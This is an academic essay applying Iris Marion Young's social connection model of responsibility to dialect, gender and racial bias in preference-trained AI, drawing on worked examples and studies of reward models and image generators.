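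Iris Marion Young, the political philosopher behind the social connection model, says in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that structural injustice exists when people's combined actions within institutions put large categories of people under a systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving others power or plentiful resources. Most of the people involved are pursuing their own goals within accepted rules.

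Choices that look harmless one at a time can together produce structural injustice. Suppose that ten warehouses each employ a recruiter, and that each recruiter has an even chance of marking down African American English, independently of the others. The chance that all ten mark down an applicant who writes in that dialect is 1 in 1,024. Now suppose that all ten warehouses switch to the same language model, which has an even chance of having the same bias. The expected amount of bias has not changed, but the chance that she is marked down at all ten is now 1 in 2. Each company could still truthfully say that the model was no more likely to be biased than its old recruiter.

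### Sandy's search for an apartment

Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, explains the idea with the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A property developer buys her apartment building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. She already spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus and hopes to live nearer to work, but most homes near the mall are single-family houses, and the few apartments cost too much. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. After two months of searching, she settles for a one-bedroom apartment 45 minutes' drive from the mall and uses her savings for a down payment on a car. Then she learns that she must deposit three months' rent, which she can't pay, so she and her children may become homeless.

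Young considers this an injustice rather than bad luck, because anyone could predict that a city which leaves housing to the market will have too few decent, affordable homes. Yet it could happen without anyone treating Sandy badly. One rental agent even goes out of his way to help her. The landlord could have kept the building, but neither law nor custom required him to. Affluent young professionals who wanted to live in the city center gave investors a reason to convert old buildings, without knowing anything about Sandy. Highways and rail lines that planners laid out long ago also limit where she can live, and Young counts such lasting results of earlier decisions as part of the structure.

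Individual wrongs can make such a situation worse. Young thinks that landlords who fail to maintain their buildings, and banks that refuse to lend in whole neighborhoods, deserve blame and punishment. But a city could punish all of them and still have too few apartments that a sales clerk can afford.

### Finding fault and sharing responsibility

Most judgments of responsibility follow what Young calls the liability model. Under this model, an agent is responsible for a harm if they caused it by a voluntary action and knew enough about the situation. She includes strict liability, which requires no fault. She thinks law and morality need this model, but that it is not enough when a harm comes from a structure.

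Young's main example in the later essay is the sweatshop. Factory owners who break labor law should be punished. But an owner may also be close to bankruptcy and under pressure from exporters, who are in turn under pressure from well-known brands. The retailer J. C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in more than 80 countries, according to a 2001 paper that Young cites.

Young proposes the social connection model for such cases. In this model, everyone whose actions contribute to the processes that produce an injustice has a responsibility to work to change those processes, even if nobody can trace a particular part of the outcome to a particular person. She lists five ways this responsibility differs from liability.

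Under Young's model, finding one party at fault does not clear the others, as convicting one suspect in court usually does. If investigators found that the AI developer had been negligent about dialect, employers who judge forklift drivers by their cover notes would still have something to change. Young also questions conditions that people assigning liability take as normal. Someone looking for fault would ask whether the logistics company departed from accepted hiring practice, while Young would ask whether the accepted practice is fair.

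The third difference is that responsibility in this model is mainly forward-looking. A robbery is over before anyone looks for the robber, but a structure keeps producing harm. Young writes that activists rarely ask for a sweatshop to close, because two more are likely to open elsewhere. The past still matters to her as a guide to how the structure works. Fourth, people share the responsibility. Each person bears it personally but only in part, and nobody can separate her part from the rest. Finally, people can discharge it only by acting together, since one shopper's boycott won't change working conditions. Young calls this political responsibility, in a sense that need not involve the state and includes trying to persuade other people.

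On this view even the victims share the responsibility, which can sound harsh. Young includes them because garment workers have the strongest interest in ending sweatshops and know things that outsiders don't. She cites research showing that employers' monitoring schemes often fail, or do harm, when they leave workers out. Similarly, people who write in African American English would probably spot a badly designed dialect test, such as one built from sentences that no speaker would write.

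Young also has a practical reason for separating responsibility from blame. People who feel accused tend to defend themselves and point to someone else, which is always possible when many people contribute to an injustice. The recruiter and the support staff who refer a complaint to each other fit this pattern. It is less clear that companies will act if nobody blames them, since they can respond to a request to share responsibility with a token gesture, such as sponsoring a conference.

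### Applications to machine learning

Several philosophers have used Young's theory to think about biased algorithms. None of the works discussed here is about preference training, so applying them to the warehouse ranking takes some extra reasoning.

Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, criticizes the mathematical measures that researchers use to test predictive algorithms for fairness. One of them is calibration within groups:

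$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s,\; G=g) = s$$

Here $S$ is the score an algorithm gives a person, $G$ is the person's group, and $Y$ is 1 if the predicted event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The equation has to hold for every score and every group. For example, if an algorithm predicts who will repay a loan, the equation requires that 70 percent of the people in each group with a score of 0.7 repay it.

Kasirzadeh argues that most measures of algorithmic fairness are about distribution. They check whether an algorithm gives each group its proper share of something, such as loans or accurate predictions, so they can miss the injustice that makes people need the loans. In Kasirzadeh's example, Mandy, a low-paid single mother, is losing her home in a city where a technology company has driven up rents. The company's loan algorithm meets a fairness standard, and she gets the maximum loan. She still can't afford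 to live there, and the loan will probably leave her deeper in debt. Kasirzadeh thinks the moral importance of fairness measures depends on the surrounding power relations, but does not reject the measures themselves.

A hiring algorithm could have a similar problem. Suppose 60% of forklift drivers do the job well, whichever dialect they use, but supervisors give good ratings to 60% of those who use standard English and only 45% of those who use African American English. An algorithm that predicts these ratings from each group's average would score every standard English speaker 0.60 and every African American English speaker 0.45. Its scores would be perfectly calibrated to the supervisors' ratings, and would pass the supervisors' prejudice on to new applicants.

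In *AI and Structural Injustice*, Himmelreich and Lim describe an algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients with complex needs for a special treatment program. It predicted medical costs without significant racial bias. But the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Himmelreich and Lim suggest several reasons for the lower spending, including stereotypes among medical staff, longer distances to care and patients' lack of trust.

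They argue that a theory of structural injustice is a better basis for governing AI than a list of harms and benefits or a statement of values. One advantage is that such a theory can help people anticipate flaws. Someone who knew about the unequal spending, for example, could have predicted the health algorithm's flaw before any hospital used it. But they use "AI" to mean statistical methods that make predictions or decisions from data, and it can be harder to say in advance what a preference-trained model will treat as a sign of merit.

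Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, are more concerned with who should act. They argue that AI bias exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse, and they object to treating it as a fault in an algorithm that engineers should repair. In their view, bias can start before anyone writes code. In the United States, for instance, cystic fibrosis mostly affects white people and receives 3.4 times as much research funding per patient as sickle cell anemia, which is similarly severe and mostly affects Black people. Such differences influence which problems developers choose and what data they can get. Lin and Chen conclude that everyone who takes part in the unjust structure shares a responsibility to reform it.

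Lin and Chen mainly discuss health care, but they say that such bias can also occur in hiring. They focus on supervised learning, but their account also fits part of preference training, because a reward model learns from raters' choices much as a medical system learns from doctors' labels. Raters' mistakes are harder to show, however. A doctor who grades a photograph of an eye can be wrong about whether the patient has a disease, but there may be no agreed fact that makes one chatbot answer more professional than another. Lin and Chen's definition also excludes a model that copies prejudice without making any inequality worse, though the example of the ten warehouses suggests that such copying may become harmful once many employers use the same model.

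Silva (2025), in *Justice and AI Fairness*, prefers Young's theory to John Rawls's partly because Young's allows for groups in which people describe their experiences and name the prejudice they face. Silva argues that without such names, prejudice goes undetected and AI reproduces it. Raters who have never heard anyone object to the word "professional" would have little reason to question an instruction that uses it.

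In her chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), Jude Browne treats an injustice as structural when nobody can trace it to its causes. If people can trace a harm to someone, even indirectly, it is a matter of liability. New knowledge can therefore turn a structural injustice into one that is somebody's fault, as climate science has done with some kinds of pollution. On this account, the dialect penalty began to move out of the structural category when researchers measured it in reward models. Browne notes that the change can also go the other way, when people hand decisions to neural networks that nobody can interpret.

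Browne still thinks people should address an injustice that they can't trace. They can campaign for new laws or moral rules without first finding a culprit. Her book, *Political Responsibility and Tech Governance*, applies this approach to AI, including recruitment algorithms, and discusses governing new technology through public bodies with lay members.

*Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Buddeberg, 2026) combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. Apel held that everyone who communicates with others shares responsibility for uncovering common problems, discussing them and making sure that somebody is assigned to solve them. Buddeberg applies this to AI in general, arguing that people should keep examining AI systems and the rules for using them, and that those affected can demand reasons. The rejected applicant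 could then ask why she ranked low and why employers use cover notes to choose forklift drivers at all. But the right to join this discussion is worth less to her if she has to spend her free time looking for work.

### What each participant should do about the ranking

Young thought that some people should do more than others. Her 2003 lecture offers four considerations: connection, power, privilege and interest. In the full version of *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) and her posthumous book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), connection is what makes someone responsible in the first place, and collective ability replaces it on the list. In a talk reported by the Carnegie Council, Young presented the considerations as a way to decide where to put one's energies, since nobody can work on everything.

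Power means influence over the processes that produce the injustice. The AI developer can retrain the model for all its customers. The logistics company can't do that, but it controls its own hiring and could stop asking forklift drivers for cover notes. A regulator could make every developer test for dialect bias. Young mentions a familiar argument for state labor standards that also applies here. Under such standards, decent employers need not fear competitors who save money by treating people worse.

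A single rater has very little power. Suppose raters made 10,000 comparisons between answers that differed only in dialect, and chose standard English 6,000 times. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the standard version would score about 0.405 higher. If one rater made 50 of those comparisons and chose standard English in 40, removing her comparisons would reduce the gap only to about 0.401. An ordinary user of the developer's chatbot has even less influence, although her letters and feedback may add slightly to the demand for standard English.

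Young uses "privilege" to mean the advantages people get from an unjust structure. Those who benefit have a special responsibility because they can adapt to change without serious hardship. The developer earns money from the model, and the logistics company saves on recruiters' wages. A user who writes standard English may get an interview partly because the model marks other people down, even though she has no say in how the company hires. She could reasonably do something modest, such as supporting a campaign for fairer screening. A rater on low pay may benefit from the same prejudice when she applies for other jobs, but she can less easily afford to lose her current job by complaining. A regulator gets no obvious advantage from the penalty, so its responsibility comes mainly from its power.

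People who write in African American English have the strongest interest in ending the penalty, and Young thinks that those who suffer an injustice should have particular influence over the remedy. Some raters and users may belong to this group. But Browne cites a warning from Tamara Jugov and Lea Ypi against giving victims duties that would burden them heavily. The developer could pay speakers of the dialect to help design its tests, instead of expecting rejected applicants to do it for free. The logistics company also has an interest in ending the penalty, because it is losing good drivers. Young points out that the most powerful participants often prefer things as they are, so people with less power must pressure them. Regulators may need such pressure too.

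Collective ability is the ability to use an existing organization to bring about change. One employer that asks for a dialect test may be refused, but an employers' association could make the test a condition of buying any screening model. Raters with a union could refuse an unfair instruction together, and users could work through a consumer group. Maeve McKeown, writing in the same volume as Browne, explains why such alliances can work. She uses Thomas Wartenberg's example of a teacher, whose grades have power over students only because parents, universities and employers take them seriously. Similarly, a model's rankings have power only while companies act on them.

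Young gives no formula for weighing these considerations against each other. They all imply that the developer has a large responsibility and an ordinary user a small one. The rater's responsibility is harder to judge. If she speaks the dialect herself, she may care a great deal about the penalty but be unable to do anything about it, particularly if the developer doesn't let raters talk to one another.

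### Whether people who do nothing deserve blame

In her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice*, Martha Nussbaum objects that Young can't exclude blame from her theory. Nussbaum argues that someone who ought to help change an unjust structure, and doesn't, is guilty of that failure once the time to act has passed.

Browne replies with the example of Rosa, who rents a house near London because she needs to live within reach of her job. She adds slightly to the demand that prices other people out of the city. Browne thinks that if Rosa were at fault for this, she would also be at fault for thousands of other injustices, and that nobody could meet such a standard. She compares political responsibility to an imperfect duty, such as the duty to help people in need, which leaves us free to decide whom to help and how. Young similarly wrote that political responsibility leaves people considerable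 discretion.

This is a good defense of Rosa, but it only partly answers Nussbaum. Someone who could easily help and never does anything about any injustice has also failed in an imperfect duty. People also have less discretion when nobody else can do the job. If only one company can retrain a model, it can't justify ignoring the dialect penalty by saying it has chosen to work on homelessness.

One can also criticize people without giving a final verdict on them. Zheng's *Moral Criticism and Structural Injustice* distinguishes summative criticism, which conclusively judges how someone has performed, from formative criticism, which aims only to help them improve. Zheng thinks the penalties attached to summative criticism are justified only under certain conditions. Telling a job seeker that her idea of a professional letter puts other applicants at a disadvantage would be formative. Summative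 criticism would be much more appropriate for a developer that ignored three years of test results.

Andrea Sangiovanni, another critic Browne discusses, thinks even tiny contributions to a harm can be wrong. He imagines a man wired to a torture machine with fifty million switches, each of which also turns on the lights in somebody's house. No single switch makes a noticeable difference to the man's pain. Sangiovanni argues that if people know they are contributing to such harms and have reasonable alternatives, their indifference is objectionable. Browne answers that the switches are too directly connected to the pain to count as a structural process, and that individuals like Rosa often have no reasonable alternative.

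Preference training is in some ways closer to the switches than to the housing market. If the developer records who made each choice, it can remove one rater's comparisons and calculate the difference they made, and the rater can usually choose the other answer. A rater who knew about the dialect penalty and kept adding to it could therefore say that her contribution was very small, but not that it was untraceable. Most raters presumably don't know about the penalty, and some may not notice that they lean against a dialect. In *Bias, Structure, and Injustice*, Zheng argues against the philosopher Sally Haslanger that such implicit biases, and individuals' responsibility for them, are important to addressing structural injustice. If so, helping raters notice these biases could be part of changing the structure, though it would not be enough.

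### Powerful agents who could end an injustice

McKeown thinks that Young makes structural injustice look too much like an accident. She distinguishes three kinds:

- It is pure if nobody intends or could foresee it, and nobody has the capacity to put it right.
- It is avoidable if powerful agents could foresee it and put it right but fail to do so.
- It is deliberate if powerful agents could put it right but keep it going because they benefit from it.

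Young treats Sandy's situation as roughly the first kind, but McKeown considers it avoidable. McKeown cites the sociologist Matthew Desmond, who reports that in American housing courts, 90 percent of landlords have lawyers and 90 percent of tenants do not. A program that gave families in the South Bronx legal help between 2005 and 2008 prevented eviction in 86 percent of cases. Governments could pay for more such programs, and landlords could lower rents. McKeown's example of deliberate injustice is the clothing industry, where she thinks multinational companies actively keep sweatshop labor cheap.

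In her view, agents who could end an injustice and don't, or who deliberately keep it going, bear moral responsibility as well as the blameless kind Young describes. The dialect penalty might fall into any of her three categories. It would be avoidable if the developer could find and remove it but had not bothered to. It would be deliberate if the developer left it in after finding that business customers liked the biased rankings. The general preference for standard English comes closer to a pure structural injustice, because no company or government could simply abolish it. A developer might therefore be to blame for the penalty in its model but not for the attitudes that produced it.

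Young is closer to this view than McKeown's criticism suggests, because she blames governments that fail to enforce labor standards and expects more from agents with more power. But she doesn't take those higher expectations to imply that powerful agents are at fault, which seems too generous to a developer that knows about a dialect penalty and could easily remove it. McKeown's categories are harder to apply when it is unclear what an agent can do. A developer might find that removing the penalty makes the model worse at spotting irrelevant answers, or creates a penalty against another group. It would still have a responsibility to work on the problem, but it would be less clear that it deserved blame for not solving it.

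### Using one's social role

Young anticipated the complaint that her view seems to make nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. The four considerations help answer it, but a person could apply all four and still not know what to do at work.

*What is My Role in Changing the System?* (Zheng, 2018) offers a more specific alternative. It argues that people are responsible for structural injustice through their social roles, as parents, colleagues, employers or citizens, because roles are where structure and individual agency meet. They can act on this responsibility within those roles, without having to reform the whole labor market. A purchasing manager at the logistics company could ask for the results of a dialect test before she signs the contract. An engineer who writes instructions for raters could define "professional" or leave it out. An English teacher could teach standard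 English while explaining that other dialects have grammars of their own.

This is a good answer to the complaint that shared responsibility gives nobody guidance, but its usefulness depends on how the roles are defined. A rater whose contract forbids her to discuss her work can do little as an employee, although she is still a citizen and perhaps a union member. A company can also divide up its jobs so that none includes checking for dialect bias. The executives who design the jobs would then be responsible for that omission. Buddeberg's use of Apel helps here because it includes a shared responsibility for making sure that somebody is given the task.

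### Whether an AI system could share the responsibility

Young wrote about moral agents, which for her could be individuals or organizations. The screening model might seem to share responsibility because its rankings help sustain an unjust structure, but that depends on what Young meant by being connected to an injustice, which she never fully explained. McKeown (2018), in *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility*, finds three possible meanings in Young's work (existential, dependent and causal connection) and sees problems with all of them. If causing part of an injustice were enough, a highway that cut a neighborhood off from jobs would have a responsibility to reconnect it.

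A language model resembles the highway in that it is a lasting product of past work by writers, raters and engineers, and it limits what applicants can do now. If the logistics company hires the people the model favors and later uses its own staff records to choose the next model, the old preference may carry over. Himmelreich and Lim consider it an open question how far AI is part of society's structure. Buddeberg reports that most philosophers do not think AI systems can bear responsibility, because they do not meet requirements such as freedom and the ability to act for reasons.

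Unlike a highway, the model may change its ranking when someone tells it that dialect is irrelevant. Political responsibility also does not require blame, so the objection that nobody can punish a machine does not apply. A defender of AI responsibility could argue that a system can bear this responsibility if it can recognize an injustice and work with others against it. Current models can do some of this. The screening model could tell the company that cover notes are weak evidence of how well someone drives a forklift, and suggest a driving test instead.

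Still, Young's four considerations fit the model badly. The model has some power over the ranking, but the company decides what to do with it, and the developer decides whether to retrain the model. The model gains no obvious advantage from the penalty, and it is unclear whether it has any interests. Thousands of copies can run at once, but they share the same bias unless someone corrects it, so this is not collective ability in Young's sense. Altehenger and colleagues argue that some AI systems can be blameworthy, but this would not settle the matter, because a system could be indifferent to people and still be unable to organize with anyone to change how companies hire. It makes more sense to expect the developer to train the model to give such warnings and the logistics company to act on them.

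## Where the bias comes from: raters, aggregation or earlier training

A biased output doesn't always reflect what the raters thought, so a developer may be wrong to blame them. Training sometimes passes on the raters' views, but it can also make a majority's prejudice far more common in the model's answers than it was among the raters, or favor an answer that most raters rejected. The model may also have been biased before anyone rated it.

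### When most raters prefer the biased answer

Suppose someone asks a chatbot why his new Romanian neighbor is at home on weekdays. A biased answer guesses that the neighbor lives on welfare, and a fair one guesses that he works nights. If 60 percent of raters prefer the biased answer, the fitted scores differ by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, as in the earlier dialect example. That example assumed a starting model equally likely to write either answer. Without that assumption, the exact solution for the trained model gives

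$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{biased})}{\pi^*(\text{fair})}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{biased})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\text{fair})}\times\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The left-hand side is the odds of the biased answer after training. The first factor on the right is the odds before this step, which come from earlier training. The second combines the raters' split with $\beta$, the penalty weight that the developer chooses. If the model gives only these two answers, the results are as follows:

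| Biased answers before | Biased answers after, $\beta=1$ | Biased answers after, $\beta=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 37% |
| 20% | 27% | 94% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 80% | 86% | 99.6% |

The raters are the same throughout the table, but the trained model gives the biased answer from 1.5 to 99.6 percent of the time. It matches the raters' split only when it starts out equally likely to give either answer and $\beta$ is 1. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) make this point in general in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, and add that a real starting model never favors both answers equally. They had Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, write two answers to each of many prompts. The starting model was usually far more likely to write one answer than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more moderate. Length may be part of the reason. The probability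 of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a long answer is usually much less probable than a short one, regardless of quality.

In the extreme case, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the minority's preference has almost no effect on the trained model's outputs. This can happen even when the scores are accurate. If a developer maximized the score with no penalty, the model would always give the answer that a 51 percent majority preferred.

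A small $\beta$ strengthens whatever the majority prefers, fair or biased. If 60 percent of raters had preferred the fair answer, then with an even start and a $\beta$ of 0.1 the model would have given the biased answer about 2 percent of the time. The raters who chose the welfare guess are responsible for that choice, but the developer decided, perhaps without noticing, that the model should make the guess 98 times in 100. The developer could have found this out by comparing the model's answers with the ratings.

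### When most raters prefer the fair answer

Now suppose there is a third answer, in which the chatbot refuses to speculate about the neighbor. Sixty percent of raters rank the fair answer first, the stereotyped one second and the refusal last, because they dislike chatbots that won't answer. The other 40 percent rank the stereotyped answer first, the refusal second and the fair answer last, because it strikes them as naive. The developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for each pair:

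| Answer | Wins against fair | Wins against stereotyped | Wins against refusal | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Stereotyped | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

The fair answer would win a vote against either alternative, but when the developer fits the Bradley–Terry formula to these choices, the stereotyped answer scores about 0.31 above the fair one, which scores about 1.24 above the refusal. The reward model therefore predicts that 58 percent of raters would choose the stereotyped answer over the fair one, although only 40 percent do. If the model starts out equally likely to give any of the three answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, after training it would give the stereotyped answer about 95 percent of the time.

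This happens because each answer gets a single score for all its comparisons. Everyone prefers the stereotyped answer to the refusal, and those wins also raise its score relative to the fair answer's.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this is how the standard method works in general. They call anything that affects a rating but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". Here the hidden context is which rater made the choice. They showed that the fitted scores rank answers by their Borda count, a quantity named after an old voting rule:

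$$\mathrm{BC}(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers, $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of answers, and $p(a,b)$ is the share of raters who prefer $a$ to $b$. An answer's comparison with itself counts as one half. The Borda counts in the example are 0.63 for the stereotyped answer, 0.57 for the fair one and 0.30 for the refusal. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

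The assumption about pairs matters for responsibility because the developer decides which answers raters compare. If it showed raters the fair and stereotyped answers together more than twice as often as either of the other pairs, the fair answer would get the top score. Developers often take the pairs from the starting model's answers. A model that refuses a lot would then produce many comparisons with refusals, so earlier training can also affect the aggregation.

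Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count. If the majority here falsely claimed to prefer the refusal to the stereotyped answer, the fair answer would win with 1.2, against 1.0 for the refusal and 0.8 for the stereotyped answer. The minority could be misreporting too. If its members really thought the refusal was the worst answer, reporting that would have made the fair answer win by 1.6 to 1.4, and they made the stereotyped answer win by falsely ranking the fair one last.

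Raters who did that would be responsible for manipulating the outcome as well as for their prejudice. But if everyone reported honestly, it would be unreasonable to blame the majority for a stereotype that it voted against. The minority was prejudiced, but it lost the vote, and its preference became the model's only because of the developer's method. The developer could have known about this risk, at least since Siththaranjan and colleagues published their proof.

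Aggregation can disadvantage a group even when no rater is prejudiced. In an example from the same paper, a company uses its customers' ratings to train a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention it less, which saves most users a little time but may leave poorer students unable to see how they could afford college. Suppose that mentioning the grant inconveniences each of 80 students by one unit and benefits each of 20 others by 50 units. Mentioning it has a net benefit of 920 units, but 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving it out.

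Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always work out average benefit from such comparisons alone. The well-off students answered the question the company asked. If anyone is at fault, it is the company, for asking which answer people liked but not how much they needed it.

### Ratings of images and videos

The clearest evidence that raters' preferences reach the finished product comes from video generators. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) traced gender preferences from the ratings to the reward models and then to the videos. They first looked at two large collections of image ratings, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, for choices between pictures of a man and a woman doing the same thing, such as baking or reading. Raters in HPDv2 tended to choose the man for 18 of the 26 activities with enough data, while those in Pick-a-Pic tended to choose the woman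 for 11 of 18.

Each reward model trained on the two collections leaned the same way as its raters, although both started from the same image model, CLIP. Cai and colleagues then used each one to tune a video generator. They asked the generator for videos of, for example, "an East Asian person" baking cookies, without mentioning gender. Before tuning, about 90 percent of the people in the videos were men. Tuning with HPSv2.0, the reward model from HPDv2, raised this to about 96 percent, while PickScore, from Pick-a-Pic, lowered it to about 69 percent.

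The two collections differ in more than the raters' taste, so comparing them can't by itself show that the ratings caused the difference. Cai and colleagues therefore made two artificial sets of 2.94 million comparisons each, one in which the man always won and one in which the woman did. After tuning with the resulting reward models, about 98 percent of the people in the videos were men with the first set and about 65 percent with the second. That is good evidence that preference data can push a model toward men or toward women. The second result also shows the influence of earlier training, because most of the people were still men even though women had won every comparison.

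An output can show more men than women without being biased in the sense used here, and adding women does not always improve it. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reward models to improve single images, repeatedly adjusting the random noise from which an image generator starts so that the image's score went up. When they used PickScore, the reward model that had brought more women into the videos, the share of images that a classifier flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe for work rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, even though the prompts were innocent, such as a request for a photo of a woman holding a cellphone.

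The Pick-a-Pic dataset came from anonymous users of a web application, who typed in prompts and picked the images they liked. A user who picks a revealing image for himself is not recommending it for everyone else's requests. Even if users are responsible for their own taste, anyone who adopts their choices as a general measure of image quality is responsible for that decision.

Abdel Magid and colleagues also tested prompts that didn't mention race, such as "a photo of a doctor", starting from noise that produced people of different races. When they altered the noise to raise the score from HPS, a reward model trained on the HPDv2 ratings, 89 percent of the people who initially did not look white ended up looking white. The figure was 76 percent for another reward model, ImageReward, and 36 percent for CLIP, which had not been trained on preference ratings. This suggests that some of the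 drift toward white came from earlier training and that training on ratings added to it. The classifier that judged race also relied on CLIP, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But when the researchers lowered the scores, people's apparent race changed much less, so the drift was not simply a side effect of altering the noise.

For pictures of people at work, the scores followed US employment statistics. Men's faces tended to score higher for jobs that mostly men do, and women's faces for jobs that mostly women do. A rater could produce this pattern without ill will, by choosing the picture that looked most like the plumbers she had met. But that doesn't explain why men's faces still scored higher for many jobs that mostly women do, when women's faces did not score higher for jobs that mostly men do.

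### What reward models for text favor

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to the warehouse case. It compares how reward models handle matching texts in White Mainstream English and African American Language, the paper's term for African American English. The models were on average 4 percent less accurate at predicting human preferences between texts in African American Language, and they often scored those texts lower.

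The loss of accuracy matters because a reward model that only reproduced people's judgments should predict them equally well in both dialects. Mire and colleagues mention that bias can come from unrepresentative preference data. If raters seldom see answers in a dialect, the reward model's scores for that dialect depend on what it learned from other examples. The developer's choice of what to have rated is then more at fault than the raters' judgments. Some of the dialect texts were machine translations, so translation errors may account for part of the difference. A lower score for a chatbot's answer also doesn't prove that the finished model would rank a job applicant lower.

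Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models for several kinds of prejudice, including both separate reward models and language models trained by direct preference optimization. One test, StereoSet, gives a short context and compares a stereotyped continuation with one that goes against the stereotype. Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, preferred the stereotyped continuation in 51 percent of all 2,123 pairs. This looks almost neutral, but differences between categories nearly canceled out. The model preferred the stereotyped continuation in 64 percent of the pairs about gender and 58 percent of those about occupations, compared with 43 percent for race and 40 percent for religion.

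Of the 16 separate reward models, 12 showed a statistically significant preference for gender stereotypes and 12 for occupational ones, and none preferred the opposite. On race, seven preferred stereotypes and seven preferred the opposite. A developer that checked only the overall figure could release a sexist reward model in good faith, but that would be careless, because breaking the figure down by category takes no extra data.

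Another test changed only the pronoun in a sentence about someone's job, and the reward models differed in which version they favored. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73 percent of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65 percent. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that this preference depends largely on the individual training run, because the models they compared had partly overlapping preference data. If so, the raters are a poor explanation for the direction of a particular model's bias, which can be found only by testing that model.

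The wording of the test also affects the results. When Ghazaryan and Dönmez added an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, Skywork-8B's figure fell from 73 to 61 percent. They did not train language models with these scores, so they can't say how much of each preference would reach a chatbot's users.

Elle tested whose opinions reward models favor by comparing the answers that seven of them scored highly with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions about politics, science and personal life. Some models were much closer to public opinion than others, but their rankings of which groups they were closest to were largely similar. The correlation between the rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean they were identical. On average, the models were closest to people from the South and people with less formal education.

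The study did not trace the opinions to their source, so it does not show that such people supplied the ratings. A model can also be further from a group's opinions without its outputs being biased. Elle also found that stereotypes varied from one reward model to another. Elle tried three ways of telling the reward models whose views to represent, such as adding "I was born as a female" to the prompt. None reliably helped with these problems, and two of the models became more likely to reward stereotyped text.

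### Bias from before the ratings

Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer with one that outputs a score. Pretraining can therefore affect the final system in two ways, through the answers the model tends to give before preference training and through the scores the reward model assigns.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests whether bias comes from earlier training. The researchers had reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma score every token in their vocabulary as a reply to a prompt, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens. The two families favored different values, and the researchers found matching differences in the probabilities that the original pretrained models gave to words. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models from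 Llama and Gemma with the same source and amount of preference data.

Since the ratings were the same, the raters can't explain why the results differed. The same honest judgments could contribute to reward models with different values in two projects. The values in this research are broader than prejudice, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found something similar for stereotypes. How well a model avoided racial and religious stereotypes depended more on its family of pretrained models than on its score on a standard benchmark. Their evidence is weaker because it is a correlation among 24 models that differ in many other ways.

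When one company pretrains a model and another tunes it, they share responsibility for bias that comes from pretraining. The first company chose the text, while the second chose which pretrained model to use and could have compared several by training small reward models on them with the same ratings. The second company therefore can't excuse itself by saying that the bias was already there when it downloaded the model.

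In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, Resnik (2025) doubts that choosing a better starting point would solve the problem. He argues that harmful bias is an inevitable result of how developers now design these models. A language model is good to the extent that it predicts human writing. To do this well, it has to capture patterns in the thinking behind that writing, and some of those patterns are prejudices.

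Resnik illustrates this with three statements about nurses: they are healthcare workers, they are likely to wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. The first is part of what the word "nurse" means, while the other two just happen to be true. There is nothing wrong with relying on the second, but it would be wrong to assume at a party that a woman in a dress is more likely to be a nurse than a man in a suit. Resnik argues that pretraining gives a model no basis for distinguishing these statements, because all three help it predict text.

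He thinks preference training can't repair this, because it replaces the poorly understood biases of a vast number of writers with those of a much smaller number of raters, who get vague instructions and whose norms will change. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also preserves some of what the developer wants to remove. He compares the process to squeezing a balloon, where pressing on one part makes another bulge.

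The formula for the trained model partly supports him. As long as the scores are finite and $\beta$ is above zero, the biased answer never disappears completely, but it can become rare. If the starting model gives the biased answer 80 percent of the time and 90 percent of raters prefer the fair one, the trained model gives the biased answer 31 percent of the time with $\beta$ at 1 and less than 5 percent with $\beta$ at 0.5. Tasks that nobody rated, such as ranking forklift drivers, are a harder problem because the effect of the ratings on them depends on how the model generalizes.

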